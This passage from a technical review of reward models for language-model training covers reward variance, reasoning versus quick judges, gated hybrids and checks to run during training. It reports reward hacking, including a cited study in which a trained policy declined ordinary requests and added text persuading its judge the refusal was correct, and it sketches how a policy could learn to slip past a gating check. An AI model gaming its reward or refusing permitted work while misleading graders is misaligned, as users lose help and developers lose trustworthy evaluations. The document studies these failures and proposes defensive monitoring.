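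When comparisons within a group produce a consistent ranking, win counts show only the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues argue that the counts also reflect how much better one answer is than another, but four ranked answers always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether they differ greatly or hardly at all. GRPO turns these counts into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Anchors allow ties, but once all the policy's answers beat every anchor, they earn the same reward and the policy stops learning from that prompt.

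Win counts suit a hybrid because they give quick wins and reasoned wins equal weight. In the earlier example, B would stay second when the judge preferred A. RRC hasn't been tested with a gate, though.

Other researchers avoid converting comparisons into scores. *Think-RM* trains the policy directly on pairwise verdicts and reports that this produces better policies than traditional methods. *CE-RM* (2026) instead proposes a generative judge that scores one answer at a time. It argues that the dominance of pairwise judging partly explains the gap between judges' benchmark scores and their usefulness in training.

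### Why accuracy is an incomplete guide

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training speed also depends on reward variance, or how widely the scores spread over the answers the policy is likely to write.

Suppose one reward model ranks four answers perfectly but scores them 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, because its scores differ widely only on answers the policy never writes. Another ranks the second and third answers in the wrong order, scoring the four 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. With RLOO, the best answer has an advantage of 0.02 under the first model and 0.60 under the second, so training with the less accurate model reinforces that answer 30 times as strongly.

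Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows as the variance shrinks:

Minimum time ∝ (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training.

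This was tested by training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. ArmoRM, a strong scalar model, was used as a substitute for human preferences. The table shows three of the reward models, all put on the same scale.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
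| Trained on dataset answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfect ranker improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation comes partly from including the artificial perfect ranker. Variance and accuracy combined gave the highest correlation, 0.94.

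The first two rows matter more in practice. A benchmark built from dataset answers would score the second model 13 points higher, although it judges the policy's own answers less accurately. Razin and colleagues found that such models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The best reward model also varied with the policy, so a developer should measure accuracy and variance on answers from the policy being trained.

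Reward variance matters most for training speed. Accuracy becomes more important in long training because the policy has time to exploit errors. In best-of-N selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The effect of variance also depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which would undo a uniform compression of the scores but also magnify meaningless differences between nearly equal answers.

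### Reward hacking of quick and reasoning judges

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without giving better answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that scalar models are vulnerable to reward hacking partly because they return a single fixed score with no measure of uncertainty.

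Two studies from 2026 compared policies trained with quick judges to policies trained with reasoning judges, and their results conflict. In both, a larger reference model labeled the training data for the smaller judges and later graded the policies.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, as the reference. Its judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, scored single answers from 0 to 9. Policies trained on quick judges eventually got near-maximum scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference rose at first and then collapsed. Larger quick judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the original policy.

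When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores kept rising, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps. But Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from one of these policies, and in all of them it declined an ordinary request and added text that persuaded the judge this was correct. The same 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing section of a newer version of Arena-Hard, just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, even though that benchmark uses a different judge, GPT-4.1. Warning against the trick in the reference judge's instructions didn't stop it.

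The policies therefore exploited both kinds of judge. Exploits of the quick judges were easy to detect because they failed on the reference, but those that worked on the reasoning judge also scored well on the reference and a public benchmark. A developer who checked only those two scores would have chosen the policy that refused to help.

Agreement with the reference did not predict any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter quick judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 85.9. Whether the judge had learned to imitate the reference's reasoning mattered more. Reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning scored 85.1 and 86.0, and policies exploited them in much the same way as they exploited the quick judges. Longer reasoning also helped. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens led to worse hacking than those that wrote about 200,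 and training with judges that wrote about 980 produced the policies the reference rated highest.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite ranking in creative writing. Their reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the policies trained on quick judges were rated higher in seven of eight matched settings. At their peaks, these policies led by an average of 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight gaps were clearly above zero. Policies trained on reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60.

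Training the judge for longer could also make the policy worse, even when the judge's accuracy improved. A policy trained with a reasoning judge saved after 250 steps (79.2% accuracy) was better than one trained with the same judge saved after 300 steps (82.3%).

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General requests | Creative writing |
| Reference | Reasons before scoring | Gives quick verdicts |
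| Training of the reasoning judges | Imitation of the reference's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on verdicts |
| Training of the policy | GRPO on scores | Online DPO, which learns directly from the preferred answer in each pair |
| Judges behind the higher-rated policies | Reasoning | Quick, in seven of eight settings |

In each study, the judges trained to work most like the reference did best. They may have missed the same flaws as the reference, so that a policy that learned to score well with the judge also scored well with the reference. Reasoning judges trained without the reference's reasoning did poorly in both studies.

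Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own reference. They had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, each with one story from a policy trained on a quick judge and one from a policy trained on a reasoning judge. It chose the quick judge's policy in 42 pairs, which shows no clear preference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained on a quick judge opened with the same line. Neither study used human raters to grade the policies, so it is still unclear whether training with reasoning judges produces better policies.

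Reasoning judges also add a lot of computation to training. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours. Pairwise judging took roughly six times as long as scoring each answer.

### Could a policy learn to avoid the reasoning judge?

A gate creates a further risk in training. Answers that the quick verdict confidently overrates receive the full inflated reward every time, so training could push the policy toward them. The exit rate would then rise and the system would become cheaper to run, which developers could mistake for an improvement.

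Suppose 2% of a policy's answers begin with a formal summary that the quick verdict overrates, with a margin well above the threshold, so the gate never sends them to the reasoning judge. The gate would look safe on a test set because the error rate would be small. But in training, those answers win nearly every comparison, so each update makes them more common.

No one appears to have tested this directly. Xu and colleagues trained policies with a gate, but they report only the total number of judge calls, not how the exit rate or the errors among exits changed during training. Their runs were also short, about 76 batches of prompts, while the policies in Liu and colleagues' study changed most after 700 steps.

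At a threshold of 1.30, the router sent 42 to 44% of comparisons to the judge on the two benchmarks but only 9% in training, where the small model's quick verdicts settled the other 91%. The share of comparisons that the small model settles on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the share it settles in training.

The type of gate probably affects the risk. Xu and colleagues' gate measures distance from the training data, so a policy that drifts toward unfamiliar answers should trigger more calls to the judge. CAMEL's and F/S-RM's gates use the model's own confidence, which can stay high on unfamiliar answers. Even the distance-based gate let through many elaborate wrong answers on RM-Bench. Ma and colleagues' reward has some protection because it calls the judge for the small model's highest scores, which are the scores training pushes a policy toward.

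### Checks to run during training

A rising reward can't reveal any of these problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. For a hybrid, a developer could run these checks at regular intervals:

1. **Audit the exits.** Send a random 1% of the comparisons settled by quick verdicts to the reasoning judge, and track how often it disagrees. In Xu and colleagues' largest run, this would have meant about 950 extra calls, or 4% more. A rising rate of disagreement would be direct evidence of the drift described above.
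2. **Track the exit rate and confidence.** If both rise while the audit or outside ratings get worse, pause training and retrain the quick verdict on recent answers.
3. **Measure the rewards within each group.** Record their spread, the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and how much of the total advantage comes from the reasoning judge's verdicts. If 10% of comparisons supply most of it, the scales probably don't match.
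4. **Have people read the answers.** Liu and colleagues found their most serious exploit this way, after the automatic scores had missed it. Counts of refusals, repeated openings and answer length can show which answers to read first.
5. **Use an outside judge.** It should come from a different model family and have no part in training or in labeling data for the reward model. Even then it can share a weakness, as GPT-4.1 did.
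6. **Test the threshold again on current answers.** The policy's answers change, and selecting the highest-scoring ones makes even a calibrated judge overconfident.
7. **Save earlier versions of the policy.** In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs with a reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 of 460, so the last version was not the best one.
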